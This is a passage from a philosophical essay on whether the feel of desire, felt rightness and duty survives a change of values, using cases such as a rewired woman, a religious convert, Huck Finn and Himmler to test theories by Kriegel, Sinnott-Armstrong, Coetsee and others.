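So the two views lead to much the same description of her experience. She has a different act in mind, but it may appeal to her in the same way as the old one did. Thinking that the feel of desire comes from its content is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect a wholly new feeling. The same applies to the woman who wants paperclips. If her old feeling represented honest acts as good, and her new one represents full boxes of paperclips as good, the two contents overlap because both represent something as good.

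If Ana's desires represented different kinds of goodness, the two views could agree that Wednesday feels different but disagree about why. Driving Mr Costa may have appeared good because it was kind, and leaving him may appear good because it is daring. If kindness and daring are part of the contents of her desires, a defender of the content view may say that the evaluative part of her experience has changed along with the act. The general goodness in Kriegel's theory would stay the same, so he would have to attribute the change to the other things she has in mind or to her emotions. Whether the moral emotions have one feel in common is a further question.

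Pearce (2016), in *A Pure Representationalist Account of Belief and Desire*, gives content an even larger role. He argues that desires differ from beliefs only in what they represent, and that desires represent things as rewarding. One of his reasons is that people can find out what they want by attending to the world. On Wednesday, Ana could picture Friday morning and notice which version seems rewarding. Pearce identifies desires with the representations of reward that neuroscientists use to explain how we learn to pursue goals. If the surgeon changed only which acts Ana's reward system represents as rewarding, both of her desires would still represent something as rewarding.

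### When a feeling starts to respond to something else

Pearce is explaining what makes a state a desire. Representationalists explain how a state feels by what it represents. *Pure* representationalists think this content alone fixes the feel. Kriegel quotes Tye's 1995 claim that phenomenal character is "one and the same as a certain sort of intentional content". *Impure* representationalists think the feel also depends on how a state represents its content, which leaves room for Kriegel's attitudes to affect it.

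To find out whether Ana's pull feels different, a pure representationalist has to find out whether it represents something different. That requires a theory of what gives a state its content. According to *tracking* representationalism, a state represents what it reliably responds to in the right conditions. In Brian Cutter and Michael Tye's version, as Bain describes it, an experience represents blue if, in the conditions in which human vision evolved, people have that type of experience when and only when something blue is present, and because it is present.

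We can apply this to Ana by supposing that her ancestors felt the pull when, and because, an act was good for them in some way, such as by earning a neighbour's trust. The surgeon can't change how her ancestors lived. So if Cutter and Tye's account extends to desires, Wednesday's pull still represents an act as good in that way and feels the same as Monday's, but it is inaccurate, like an experience of blue when nothing blue is there. This assumes that Ana is in the same type of state on both days. Cutter and Tye identify the states involved in pain by what they do, such as producing a lot of damage-avoiding behaviour. If we likewise identify Ana's pull by its tendency to draw her towards an act, it is the same type of state before and after the operation.

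Other tracking theories lead to a different answer. Pearce mentions causal theories, on which a state represents whatever it has a law-like connection with. After the surgeon rewires Ana, her pull has that connection with broken promises instead of kept ones. A pure representationalist who accepts a causal theory should expect her pull to feel different once its content has changed. If the new connection has to last for some time before the content changes, the feel might change months after the operation, with nothing new happening in her brain. Philosophers have discussed the same problem for colour, using a thought experiment called Inverted Earth.

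It is also unclear whether a feeling can track goodness or badness at all. Cutter and Tye count a condition of the body as bad if it tends to harm the body, so the same cut is worse where there are more bacteria. Critics reply that the cut would cause the same pain in either place, which suggests that pain tracks the cut and not its badness. Similarly, a broken promise might ruin someone's reputation in a village and go unnoticed in a city, yet before the operation Ana would presumably have found keeping her word appealing in both places.

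If her pull tracked kept promises themselves, and not the good that usually came of keeping them, then a causal theory gives it a very different content after the operation. The old and new contents would have no element of goodness in common, so a pure representationalist would have more reason to expect a new feeling.

### Does wanting add any feeling?

*Desire theories of pleasure and pain* suggest another answer. On the version Bain calls the orthodoxy, a pain is unpleasant because the person who has it wants not to be having it. Bain assumes that desires lack the kind of phenomenology that perceptual experiences have. If desires have no feel at all, the feel of an unpleasant pain lies entirely in the sensation.

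Suppose that Ana's chest tightens when she imagines Mr Costa waiting on his doorstep. On Monday the tightness is unpleasant because she wants it to stop, and on Wednesday it is pleasant because she wants it to continue. The sensation could be the same on both days. Surprisingly, she would then have gone from disliking it to enjoying it without any change in what it was like to have it. If the operation also gave her new sensations, her experience would change because of them and not because of what she wanted.

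Some desire theorists could avoid this result. A defender of the content view might say that wanting something involves its striking us as good, in which case wanting may have a feel of its own. Bain observes that, on this view of desire, explaining pain by a desire about the body starts to look like explaining it by an experience of something bad in the body. Heathwood could also avoid the result, since he grants that attraction affects how wanting feels. On his theory, being pleased that something is the case is wanting it to be the case and believing that it is. So Ana would be pleased on Friday that Mr Costa had missed his appointment if she wanted him to miss it and believed that he had.

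In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies argues that this combination isn't enough for pleasure. He imagines Barbara, who is watching bossaball, an unusual sport, on television in a bar. She is depressed but doesn't know it, and she wants to keep watching because she hopes to start enjoying the game. When the bartender offers to change the channel, she asks him to leave it on, and he does. She knows she has what she wants, but she feels nothing.

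Smithies instead explains desire in terms of pleasure. On his theory, to want something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in it when one imagines it or displeasure when one imagines not having it. The pleasure must be in the thing imagined. Someone who gets a pleasant tingle in his toes from the thought of rain doesn't necessarily want rain.

Ana took pleasure in imagining the drive to the hospital, and now she takes pleasure in imagining Mr Costa left behind. On this theory, pleasure could be the part of her wanting that stays the same, much as presenting-as-good is on Kriegel's theory.

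### Can a representationalist explain pleasure by desire?

Kinakin (2026) argues in *Why representationalists can't be desire theorists (and vice versa)* that no one can consistently combine these ideas, as a pure representationalist might want to. On this argument, she can't say both that the feel of Ana's tight chest depends on what it represents and that Ana enjoys it on Wednesday because she now wants to have it.

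Kinakin starts with what happens when we try to attend to our own experiences. If someone eating ice cream with honey tries to attend to her experience of sweetness, she only attends more closely to the sweetness of the honey. Philosophers call this *transparency*. Kinakin argues that representationalists must accept it, because if we could attend to an experience itself, its feel could vary independently of what it represents. But on the desire theories he discusses, an experience is pleasant because the person wants that experience itself. He thinks this is plausible only if she is directly aware of the experience, which transparency rules out.

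A representationalist could reply that someone eating ice cream doesn't have to be directly aware of her experience, as long as she believes she is having the experience she wants. Kinakin finds it implausible that the pleasantness of ice cream could consist in having a belief. He makes the same argument against philosophers who count pleasantness as part of how an experience feels and use desires only to explain why pleasantness motivates us or is good for us.

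If his argument works, it rules out the combined explanation of Ana's enjoyment but doesn't show which half is wrong. It doesn't affect Kriegel's theory, which isn't a form of pure representationalism. The argument also applies only to desires about one's own experiences. Ana wants to leave Mr Costa behind, and she may have no desire about her tight chest. Similarly, *Not Only a Messenger* proposes that painfulness consists in a frustrated desire-like attitude towards a condition of the body. This account seems to avoid Kinakin's argument because the attitude isn't about the pain.

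Aydede (2017), in *Is the experience of pain transparent?*, distinguishes a weak claim about transparency, which introspection supports, from a stronger claim that follows from representationalism. The honey example may support only the weak claim. But Kinakin's argument depends only on the stronger claim following from representationalism, which Aydede also accepts.

In *Imperative Transparency*, Martínez holds that pain motivates us to deal with threats to the body, not to get rid of the pain itself. If he is right, representationalists have less to explain. In a companion paper, *Why Intentionalists Can't Take Painkillers* (2026), Kinakin points out that people take painkillers. Someone with a headache seems to take a pill because of how the headache feels, even if she knows that nothing is wrong with her head. Kinakin considers other explanations, including that she judges the pain to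 be bad, and argues that none is both plausible and compatible with representationalism.

His argument would matter more for Ana if she started breaking promises for the thrill of it. She would then want an experience, and a pure representationalist could not explain why the thrill is pleasant by saying that she wants it.

The table compares Monday's pull with Wednesday's under each theory, assuming that Ana's new state is a desire and that the surgeon did not change her sensations.

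| Theory | What stays | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudinal theory | Presenting-as-good | The act she has in mind |
| Content view | Goodness as part of the content | The act her desire represents as good |
| Tracking representationalism, with content from ancestral conditions | The feel of the pull | Whether the pull is accurate |
| Tracking representationalism, with content from present causes | The feel of the pull, perhaps for a time | What the pull represents, and then how it feels |
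| Desire theories on which wanting has no feel | The feel of her sensations | Which sensations and outcomes please her |

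## Is there a single experience of rightness that could stay the same?

Ana's two wishes may feel alike, but perhaps only in the way wanting fish feels like wanting soup. The convert's feeling is more specific. Keeping the sabbath not only appeals to her but feels right, as repaying her debts always has. If this is her old feeling with a new object, a single feeling of rightness must be able to accompany acts as different as repaying a loan and leaving the stove unlit on a Saturday. Philosophers who study moral experience disagree about whether such a feeling exists.

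### Feeling called on to act

Maurice Mandelbaum described one candidate in *The Phenomenology of Moral Experience* (1955). In a passage that McGrath (2025) quotes in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience?*, he writes that someone who makes a direct moral judgement feels called on to do something or to refrain from it. This *felt demand* seems to come from outside her and be directed at her, and she feels that she ought to respond. For example, a man who finds a purse on a train might feel called on to hand it in, though he would rather keep the money. If Mandelbaum is right, the convert could feel called on in the same way to pay her debts and to keep the sabbath.

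In *Gripped by authority*, Horgan and Timmons (2018) give a more detailed description, based largely on the work of the philosopher Jean Hampton. Their main example comes from Ian McEwan's novel *Amsterdam*. Clive, a composer, is hiking in the Lake District when he thinks of a melody for the end of his symphony. As he writes it down, he sees a man attack a woman and drag her by the ankle. For a moment he thinks he absolutely must help her, but he hurries away to save the melody.

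On their reading, the woman's danger strikes Clive as a reason to intervene. He feels a pull towards helping that seems to come from her situation and not from anything he wants, and he feels it whether he likes it or not. Helping seems to him like something he must do, which Hampton calls "compelling rightness". The experience also gives him some motivation to help, though not enough. Horgan and Timmons call all this the *experienced authority* of moral reasons.

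Clive also feels pulled towards his melody, but that pull comes from his own desire. Horgan and Timmons make a similar comparison with dieting. Someone who breaks a diet may feel guilty, but she experiences the diet as binding only because she wanted to lose ten pounds and decided to follow it. Clive can't release himself from the woman's need by caring less about it.

This sets a stricter test for the woman who wants paperclips. If the surgeon gave her only a strong desire, she would feel drawn to paperclips much as Clive is drawn to his melody. For making paperclips to feel right to her in the way that helping feels right to Clive, it would have to seem required of her regardless of what she wanted. The surgeon might be able to produce that experience too, since a demand could seem to come from outside her even if he had put it there. Horgan and Timmons themselves think introspection can't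 show whether such experiences even present reasons as objective.

### Different wrongs, different emotions

In *Is moral phenomenology unified?*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) argues that moral experience has no single character. Kriegel's reply, *Indignation, Appreciation, and the Unity of Moral Experience*, divides this argument into two parts.

Sinnott-Armstrong distinguishes moral thinking, which is judging what is right, from moral deciding, which is resolving to do it. Either can happen without the other. Clive judges that he ought to help but decides not to, while a passer-by might run to a fallen child without consciously judging anything. Kriegel replies that moral thinking and moral deciding may still be alike because both concern right and wrong. That is true, but two states can concern the same thing and feel quite different, as fear of a dog and affection for it do.

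The main part of the argument concerns only moral thinking. Sinnott-Armstrong tentatively borrows a theory from psychology and anthropology that every society has four kinds of moral rule and that people react to violations of each kind with a different emotion.

| Area of morality | Example of a rule | Reaction to a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Don't hurt people for no reason | Anger |
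| Community | Respect your parents | Contempt |
| Purity | No incest, even between consenting adults | Disgust |
| Reciprocity | Keep your promises | Resentment |

He then asks his readers to imagine being robbed violently, eating human flesh and spitting on their father's grave. When he does this himself, he finds it hard to identify "anything interesting that is common or peculiar to these moral experiences".

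Few people would say that anger feels like disgust. But his examples differ in more than their area of morality. The reader is the victim of the robbery but the wrongdoer at the grave. Being robbed is also frightening, whoever is to blame. It would be fairer to compare how it feels to read about a robbery, a cannibal and a desecrated grave in the same newspaper. The reactions would probably still differ, but perhaps by less.

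People also say they are disgusted by a politician who cheats on his expenses, even though he doesn't make them feel nauseous. Researchers disagree about whether these people feel disgust or are using the word to describe anger. Purity may therefore feel less distinctive than the table suggests.

All four emotions are also reactions to violations, whereas the convert's feeling is about doing what she should. Someone who repays a debt doesn't resent repaying it, and someone who washes before prayer isn't disgusted by the washing. An act might feel wrong in four ways but right in only one. Sinnott-Armstrong's three examples don't test this, because nobody in them does the right thing.

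### Is felt demand too narrow or too broad?

Sinnott-Armstrong's objection to felt demand applies more directly to the convert. He considers the suggestion that people experience moral obligations as demands, based on a sense of what is fitting. He thinks such accounts are either too narrow to cover every moral obligation or too broad to identify anything important that is unique to morality.

A person can meet an obligation or act well without feeling a strong demand to do so. A tenant who pays her rent by standing order meets an obligation every month without noticing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Phenomenology*, Julia Annas compares a virtuous person's experience of acting to "flow", the absorption of someone doing a thing well. A kind nurse absorbed in making a patient comfortable may not feel any demand to do so.

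Some acts also seem good without seeming required. In Horgan and Timmons's book proposal *Illuminating Reasons*, a professor called Nicholas is leaving his office to finish an overdue article when he sees a struggling student coming up the stairs. The student has an exam the next day and has missed several appointments he made to get Nicholas's help. Nicholas knows he has no obligation to stay, but he thinks helping would be the morally best thing to do, and he reluctantly unlocks his door. Horgan and Timmons distinguish reasons that *require* an act from reasons that only *favour* it. An account of felt rightness based on demands would leave out what Nicholas feels, unless he can be free to decline a demand.

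If we loosen the idea of a demand to include such cases, it also covers things that have nothing to do with morality. A crooked picture seems to call for straightening, and a ringing telephone for an answer. Even ordinary beliefs have much of the authority that Horgan and Timmons describe. When Clive sees the man drag the woman by the ankle, he finds himself forced to believe that she is in danger, although he would prefer not to. That belief, too, seems to be imposed on him from outside. The main difference they find is that the judgement that he ought to help motivates him by itself, while the belief doesn't.

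The importance of finding a single feeling of rightness depends on what we want that feeling to explain. In *Moral Experience*, Kriegel distinguishes whether all moral experiences share some felt quality from whether only moral experiences have it. A quality that met both conditions would be the *phenomenal signature* of moral experience. He thinks philosophers can study moral experience even if it has no such signature. For example, they can ask whether indignation has its own feel or is just a mixture of unpleasant bodily sensations, thoughts about an injustice and an urge to put it right.

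The convert doesn't need a phenomenal signature either. Suppose that her debts, the sabbath and a crooked picture all give her the same felt demand, a sense that something calls for action. That sense is too broad to define morality, and "felt rightness" would be a misleading name for it, but it could still be the same before and after her conversion. It would matter more if felt demand were too narrow to cover all moral experience, because she might then have felt it about her debts before converting and now feel something else about the sabbath, such as the absorption of Annas's virtuous person.

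Gill (2008), in *Variability and moral phenomenology*, suggests that moral experience varies from person to person and may be shaped by a person's theory of morality, using examples from Ralph Cudworth to Søren Kierkegaard. The convert could still have a single feeling of rightness even if her neighbour has several or none. But if theory shapes moral experience, her conversion could have changed hers a great deal, because it changed her theory. If she now believes that all her obligations are God's commands, even repaying a debt may feel like obeying him. Repaying a debt and keeping the sabbath could then feel alike, and both could feel different from how repaying a debt felt before she converted.

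### Indignation and appreciation

Kriegel accepts that anger feels nothing like disgust but doesn't think this settles the dispute. Seeing a tree feels nothing like smelling coffee or touching velvet, yet most people would agree that perceptual experiences have something in common that thoughts lack. Kriegel takes his account of this common feature from Husserl, who held that perception presents its object "in the flesh". Coffee seems to be here now when I smell it, but not when I only think about it. This similarity is easy to miss because it is in how perception presents things, not in what it presents. Moral experiences might be alike in some equally subtle way.

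To find the similarity, Kriegel looks at moments when one emotion gives way to another. In one example, a passenger leaves his wallet on a plane, and a woman at the lost-property office returns it to him less than an hour later. He is very grateful. Then her colleague tells him that she had seen how upset he was, so she went to the gate, insisted that the crew let someone search the plane, and found the wallet herself. His gratitude grows, but he also feels what Kriegel calls *appreciation*. He now feels that she has done something good, not just good for him.

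A customer can be grateful to a slimy car salesman who cuts corners to save him a thousand dollars, but he can't appreciate the salesman in this sense. He can appreciate a stranger who helps a blind man across the road, even though the customer gains nothing from it.

Kriegel thinks anger and indignation differ in the same way. An angry person blames someone for something bad for her, while an indignant person blames someone for something bad, whoever suffers from it. A man who stubs his toe may get angry with the table, which is irrational but understandable, but it would make no sense for him to be indignant with it. A newspaper reader can be indignant about the treatment of people she will never meet, but Kriegel thinks she can be angry about it only by identifying with them.

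Indignation and appreciation share what Kriegel calls *felt objectivity*. The person feeling them may be involved in what happened, as the passenger was, but her evaluation doesn't depend on her involvement. In both emotions she also holds someone morally responsible, through blame in indignation and praise in appreciation. On Kriegel's attitudinal theory, the blame and praise are part of how the emotions present people, but he thinks the similarity holds whichever theory one prefers.

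The comparison of gratitude with appreciation is convincing, and it fits what Horgan and Timmons say about Clive, whose reason to help also seems independent of what he wants. The two descriptions start from different cases but agree on something like impartiality. Impartiality can't be the whole of moral experience, though, because a visitor to a gallery may admire a stranger's painting without any thought of her own interests. Kriegel also needs the idea of moral responsibility to distinguish indignation and appreciation from feelings like hers.

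Responsibility fits some moral emotions better than others. Kriegel counts five emotions as moral by their very nature: indignation, appreciation, guilt, respect and contempt. Disgust is not among them, and he never says what it shares with the rest. Someone disgusted by the idea of eating human flesh may not be blaming anyone, for example if she is thinking of starving sailors who had no choice. Kriegel accepts even less of the theory of four areas than Sinnott-Armstrong does, so he may think that such disgust isn't a moral emotion. But then people who care about purity might say that he has left out part of morality.

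Respect and contempt, as he uses the terms, respond to a person's dignity rather than to anything she has done. He acknowledges that he also leaves open whether they have anything in common with indignation and appreciation.

His account also doesn't easily cover the convert's feeling. Indignation and appreciation are usually reactions to what other people have done, and guilt is a reaction to one's own wrongdoing. Kriegel asks whether guilt has a positive counterpart, an emotion that by its nature concerns one's own responsibility for something morally good, and he leaves the question open. Pride doesn't qualify, because people also feel it about things that aren't moral, such as their running times and their gardens. The emotion he asks about is roughly what the convert would feel after keeping a sabbath. Her feeling beforehand, when keeping it seems called for, is closer to Mandelbaum's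 demand.

### Does unemotional judgement have the same feel?

A judge sentencing her tenth fraudster of the week may feel no indignation but still believe that he acted wrongly. If there is a single experience of rightness and wrongness, it should be present in her case too.

Kriegel answers that a person can turn an emotion into a belief by *endorsing* it, that is, by taking it at face value. Suppose the judge was indignant about the first fraudster. Her indignation presented him as blameworthy. When she endorses it, she comes to believe that he is blameworthy, and this belief can remain after she has calmed down. Kriegel calls such a belief "affectively cold". Still, she blames the fraudster in both the emotion and the belief, and according to Kriegel this is what makes each of them moral.

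This shows that they carry the same information, but not that they feel the same. Reading that the soup is hot and burning one's tongue on it also provide much the same information, but they feel different. Kriegel partly avoids the problem by requiring only a general similarity between emotion and belief and allowing that they feel different. But if we ignore how the blame enters the experience, the similarity that remains is too thin to be what people mean when they say an act feels wrong.

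General beliefs are even harder to explain, because a person may believe that genocide is wrong without ever having been indignant about a particular one. Kriegel offers a chain of similarities, which he admits is only a sketch. Indignation about the Holocaust leads to a belief that the Germans are to blame for it. That belief closely resembles the belief that this genocide was wrong, which in turn resembles the belief that genocide is wrong. Each step is reasonable, but the resemblance to the first belief can weaken along the way. By the end, shared concepts such as genocide and wrongness connect the beliefs.

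Kriegel adds that anyone who thinks beliefs have no feel can ignore the problem, because on that view beliefs aren't moral experiences. This protects the unity of moral experience but helps little with the case of a convert who calmly concludes that she ought to keep the sabbath. Either her conclusion feels like her old conclusions about debts because they share the concept of what she ought to do, or there is no feeling to compare.

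In *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement*, Eggers (2022) discusses psychopaths and people with frontotemporal dementia, among other cases, and finds no sound basis for a plausible version of the claim that moral judgements consist of emotions. If that claim were true, anyone making a moral judgement would have to be feeling something.

McGrath sees no need to find a feeling that all moral judgements share. She points out that we can believe a friend is wearing a blue shirt because we see it or because he texts us about it. The text doesn't show that there is no experience of blue, and reading it needn't feel like seeing the shirt. Similarly, some moral judgements rest on moral experience and others don't. This seems the better answer, though it implies that the judge's verdict on the tenth fraudster doesn't involve whatever experience of wrongness there is.

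### What counts as a moral experience?

McGrath also doubts that philosophers are all discussing the same thing. They largely agree about what a visual experience is, but by "moral experience" Mandelbaum means felt demands, while Robert Audi has in mind emotions such as indignation. Eric Wiland uses the term for whatever experience can give someone moral expertise, which for him includes various pleasures and pains. McGrath objects that on this definition breaking a toe might be a moral experience. Whether the convert's moral experience has changed would also depend on the definition. She might have gained new emotions without new pleasures or pains, or might feel the same demands with different emotions.

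McGrath's own proposal begins with the idea that some properties have a sense suited to them. A person can tell that a pretzel is salty by looking at it, but tasting it gives her more direct access to its saltiness. For a moral equivalent, McGrath turns to Maria von Herbert, who had studied Kant's moral philosophy and wrote to him about her despair. McGrath supposes that Maria knew what morality required and why, yet Maria told Kant, "Nothing attracts me." McGrath compares her to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who has learned everything that books can teach about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room and never seen red. Maria likewise does not feel drawn to or repelled by things that matter morally.

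On this account, a moral experience is a perception that leads to a moral judgement with the help of feeling. For example, someone in a car park sees a frustrated parent hit a child, recoils and judges the act cruel. McGrath leaves open whether one can see the cruelty itself.

This gives the term "moral experience" a clear use, but it unites moral experiences mainly by their function. The feeling that helps serve that function could be anger in the car park and disgust elsewhere, and both would count. The only other common features McGrath offers are pull and repulsion, which are about as general as valence. On her account, then, the convert can keep having moral experiences after her conversion, but they need not feel as they did before.

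It also allows for moral experiences that are systematically wrong. McGrath says that colour experience would still be colour experience if it always misled us about colours, and she takes the same view of moral experience. If the surgeon's patient recoiled at seeing someone melt down a box of paperclips and judged that it was cruel, she might be having a moral experience, though a misleading one. She would not be having one if she recoiled but judged only that there were now fewer paperclips, because that isn't a moral judgement.

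### From harm to purity

Suppose Sinnott-Armstrong is right that the areas of morality feel different from one another. Helen has always been angry about cruelty to people but has never thought about farm animals. Then she comes to care about them, and a report about a slaughterhouse makes her as angry as a report about a beating. Her values have changed within the area of harm, so her anger could well be the same feeling with a new object.

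Peter used to think that anything harmless was permissible. He then joins a strict religious community and comes to feel that certain foods defile the people who eat them. He used to react to wrongdoing mostly with anger, but now he often reacts with disgust, so his moral life feels different. But he has felt disgust at rotten meat since childhood, so the feeling itself is not new to him. A shift from one area of morality to another can therefore change how a person's moral experience feels without giving them a new quale.

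A change in values within one area can also change the feeling. Sinnott-Armstrong claims that moral experience is not unified even across different relations to harm. Helen may feel angry with the slaughterhouse but guilty when she remembers the meat she ate, and she may never have felt guilty about food before.

The convert's case is less clear, because the sabbath can belong to more than one area. If she thinks of it as something she owes God in return for what he has given her, it is a matter of reciprocity, and working on a Saturday might feel like failing to repay a loan. If she thinks of it as a holy day that work would defile, it is closer to purity, and working might feel unclean. Two converts who keep the same rules could therefore have different feelings about them, and one person could move from the first feeling to the second over the years without doing anything differently.

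Paperclips don't belong to any of the four areas, so on Sinnott-Armstrong's view the surgeon would have no single feeling of rightness to attach to them. He could make the woman angry with people who throw paperclips away, or disgusted by rusty ones, and her moral life would feel different in each case. If Kriegel is right, the surgeon could carry over at least something from her old moral emotions. She might be indignant to read that one stranger had destroyed another's paperclips, provided that it struck her as bad in itself and not just as a setback to what she wanted.

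## Do people with opposite values feel the same sense of duty?

Many people hold values that others find abhorrent, and some of them describe a sense of duty. Suppose one man feels bound to return a runaway slave and another feels bound to hide him. If their feelings are alike, the same feeling can accompany opposite values, and a person could change sides without gaining a new feeling.

### Huck's guilt

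In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) discusses three people whose moralities he calls bad, meaning only that he deeply disapproves of their principles. The first is Huck, the hero of Mark Twain's novel, a white boy from Missouri who is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they approach a free state, Jim grows excited and Huck starts to feel guilty. He asks himself what Miss Watson ever did to him to deserve such bad treatment. He tries to believe that he isn't to blame, fails, and almost wishes he were dead. When Jim says that he may have to steal his own children out of slavery, Huck resolves to paddle ashore and report him, and at once feels "light as a feather". But when two slave hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, Huck says the man is white. He goes back to the raft feeling low because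 he is sure he has done wrong.

Guilt often follows the same course as Huck's. A boy who had helped a friend hide stolen money might make similar excuses, feel relieved when he decided to own up, and feel low after losing his nerve. Readers who think slavery is an atrocity can easily recognise what Huck feels. This suggests that ordinary guilt about a good deed is at least conceivable, although a novel can't show what real boys in Missouri felt.

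Huck's values are also more ordinary than they first seem. He thinks people shouldn't steal, or harm people who haven't harmed them. As Bennett points out, he never considers that nobody can own a person and that helping Jim escape therefore isn't theft. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn’s Conscience*, notes that Huck even sympathises with the stranger who owns Jim's children. Huck therefore resembles the woman who makes paperclips because she believes they are conscious. Most people would feel guilty about robbing someone, and Huck feels guilty because he falsely believes he has done so. It would not be surprising if his guilt felt like anyone else's.

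Back on the raft, Huck wonders whether he would feel better if he had given Jim up, and decides, "I'd feel just the same way I do now." Huck is comparing how he would feel after two opposite acts, but he may mean only that he would feel just as bad, not that he would have the same feeling. On Bennett's reading, he would have obeyed his conscience and then suffered out of sympathy for Jim rather than guilt.

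Later in the novel, Huck feels to blame for something he knows he didn't cause, and concludes that a person's conscience "ain't got no sense". Many people have felt this kind of guilt. If guilt can arise in someone who doesn't believe he has done wrong, it could probably also persist after his beliefs about what is wrong change.

### Himmler's burden

Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, had principles much further from ordinary ones. In a speech to SS generals about the murder of the Jews, he said most of them knew what it meant to see hundreds of corpses lying together, and he praised them for enduring this and remaining "decent fellows". When his physician, Kersten, protested about the suffering, Himmler replied that it would be "a great burden for me to bear". Bennett calls this the language of morality. He thinks Himmler felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it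 on principle.

People with good principles sometimes override their sympathy too. In another of Bennett's examples, a sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. She may have to ignore her sympathy for him to do what she should. If Bennett is right, Himmler's experience was like hers in one respect, since both felt sympathy that conflicted with a principle.

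But there is little evidence that Himmler felt the pull of duty as she might. A commander who wants his men to keep killing has a motive for telling them that it is hard and noble, whatever he feels. His remark to Kersten was a reply to criticism. Bennett mentions Himmler's nausea and stomach convulsions, which Kersten attributed to a divided mind. Even if Kersten was right, the symptoms would be evidence of a conflict but wouldn't show whether duty, hatred or ambition opposed Himmler's sympathy. Himmler said in the speech that he was not interested "in the slightest" in what happened to a Russian or a Czech, so he may have had less sympathy to override than Bennett thinks.

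Whether Himmler's feeling resembled the mother's doesn't depend on how we define "conscience." If a real conscience must respond to what is good, then he can't have felt the call of conscience, but his feeling could still have been like hers.

Bennett's third example, the eighteenth-century theologian Jonathan Edwards, thought that God was right to condemn sinners to endless torment and that the saints in heaven would not pity them. Bennett suspects that sympathy played little part in Edwards's life. So a sense that something is right may come with painful conflict in one person but not in another, and their overall experiences would then differ even if the sense of rightness were the same.

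### Feeling a reason without believing in it

Bennett thinks that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in and that only a feeling holds him back. When Jim calls him a true friend who kept his promise, Huck feels sick, but he never treats friendship or the promise as a reason to change his plan.

Coetsee, in *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons*, proposes that Huck responds to moral reasons for helping Jim without believing they are moral reasons. Huck experiences certain considerations, such as Jim's being a person like him, as pointing him towards helping. Coetsee compares him to Jasmine, a young jazz pianist who has never studied theory. When the band plays a chord in a certain way, Jasmine hears it as directing her to the next chord, though she couldn't explain why. In Huck's case, the direction also has a moral authority that seems to come from outside him.

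This account separates believing that one has a duty from feeling the force of a reason, though the two usually go together. Huck believes that he ought to report Jim but feels a reason to help him. Coetsee also describes the reverse case. Silas, a psychopath of the kind philosophers imagine, learns the correct moral theory from an expert and accepts it. When he hears that a man is in pain, he correctly infers that he ought to help, but feels no demand to do so.

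Huck still feels his conscience, and he seems to feel the force of Miss Watson's claims as well as Jim's. Coetsee's account allows for this, because a person can appreciate something as a moral reason even when it isn't one. The same kind of feeling could then have opposed objects, pulling Huck in opposite directions on the same afternoon.

Twain, however, describes the two pulls differently. Huck's conscience scorches him and supplies arguments, while Jim's words sap his resolve and make him feel sick. This fits Bennett's reading better than Coetsee's. Coetsee attributes an appreciation of moral reasons to Huck mainly because many readers want to give him moral credit. That is a reason to look for more than luck behind his choice, but it isn't direct evidence of how he felt. Philosophers also disagree about whether he deserves the credit. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) reports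 and rejects James Montmarquet's argument that Huck's act isn't praiseworthy because he doesn't believe he should help Jim.

Clarke raises another problem. At the end of the novel, Huck helps his friend Tom Sawyer turn Jim's rescue into a cruel game that lasts three weeks. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and Huck says "there warn't ever anything could a worked better". This makes it hard to believe that Huck has a steady sense of Jim's claims on him. The problem weakens Coetsee's interpretation of the novel more than the general account, since Huck could have felt those claims on the river and lost the feeling later, and other people might feel such claims more reliably.

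### A conversion and a wrong feeling

Coetsee also describes a religious conversion. Sid's parents keep a sacred object on a pedestal, and as a boy he puts it back whenever it falls, purely out of habit. Later he feels a reason to put it back, because his parents would scold him if he didn't. After some art classes, he feels that the room looks incomplete with the object on the floor. Finally he converts and feels solemnly directed to put it back because it is sacred. Coetsee thinks the feeling is different each time, though Sid does the same thing.

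Avoiding a scolding plausibly feels different from honouring something sacred. But Coetsee says only that the latter feeling is new to Sid "in this context". Sid may already have felt something like it about telling the truth or visiting a sick friend. The example is therefore better evidence that moral reasons feel different from other reasons than that new moral reasons feel different from old ones. Similarly, the woman who now keeps the sabbath could feel about it the way she already felt about repaying her debts.

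Coetsee uses another version of Silas to argue that what a state does can't settle whether it is an appreciation of moral reasons. This Silas is as quick to stop violence as a kind person, but he helps to relieve an itch that other people's pain gives him. Coetsee then imagines someone born with all the usual moral dispositions but the wrong feelings, who feels titillation where other people feel moral admiration.

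A functionalist could object that this is impossible, because an itch makes people want to scratch and say that they itch. If Silas had all of a kind person's dispositions, he would not have an itch. Even if that is right, two people can behave equally well for a long time while feeling quite different things, and watching them help strangers wouldn't reveal the difference.

Like Horgan and Timmons, Coetsee thinks that moral reasons seem to bind us regardless of what we want. Someone who feels that she should take a lonely neighbour to a baseball game doesn't feel that she could escape the reason by acquiring "the thoroughly altered sensibilities of (say) a sophisticated Nazi". That seems right, but the Nazi might feel the same about his own duties. He might think that a kinder man in his position would be just as bound by them, but too weak to carry them out. If so, feeling bound regardless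 of what we want doesn't depend on having good values.

### How psychologists measure moral conviction

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on a related question, in which psychologists ask people about real political issues. It defines a moral conviction as an attitude that a person believes reflects her core feelings or beliefs about right and wrong. Researchers let participants judge whether an issue such as abortion or taxation is a moral one, rather than deciding in advance. They ask how far people's feelings about the issue are connected to their core moral beliefs, or based on fundamental questions of right and wrong, usually on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very much".

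The researchers distinguish this from how strong or important an attitude is. A football supporter may care intensely about who manages the team without thinking the other candidates would be immoral choices.

Whatever their views, the more moral conviction people have about a position, the more they tend to see it as objectively true and to think it applies everywhere. Across 21 issues, moral conviction had a correlation of 0.50 with seeing the position as objectively true and 0.44 with thinking it applied everywhere, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These beliefs somewhat resemble the felt independence that Coetsee describes, though believing that something is a fact is not the same as feeling its authority.

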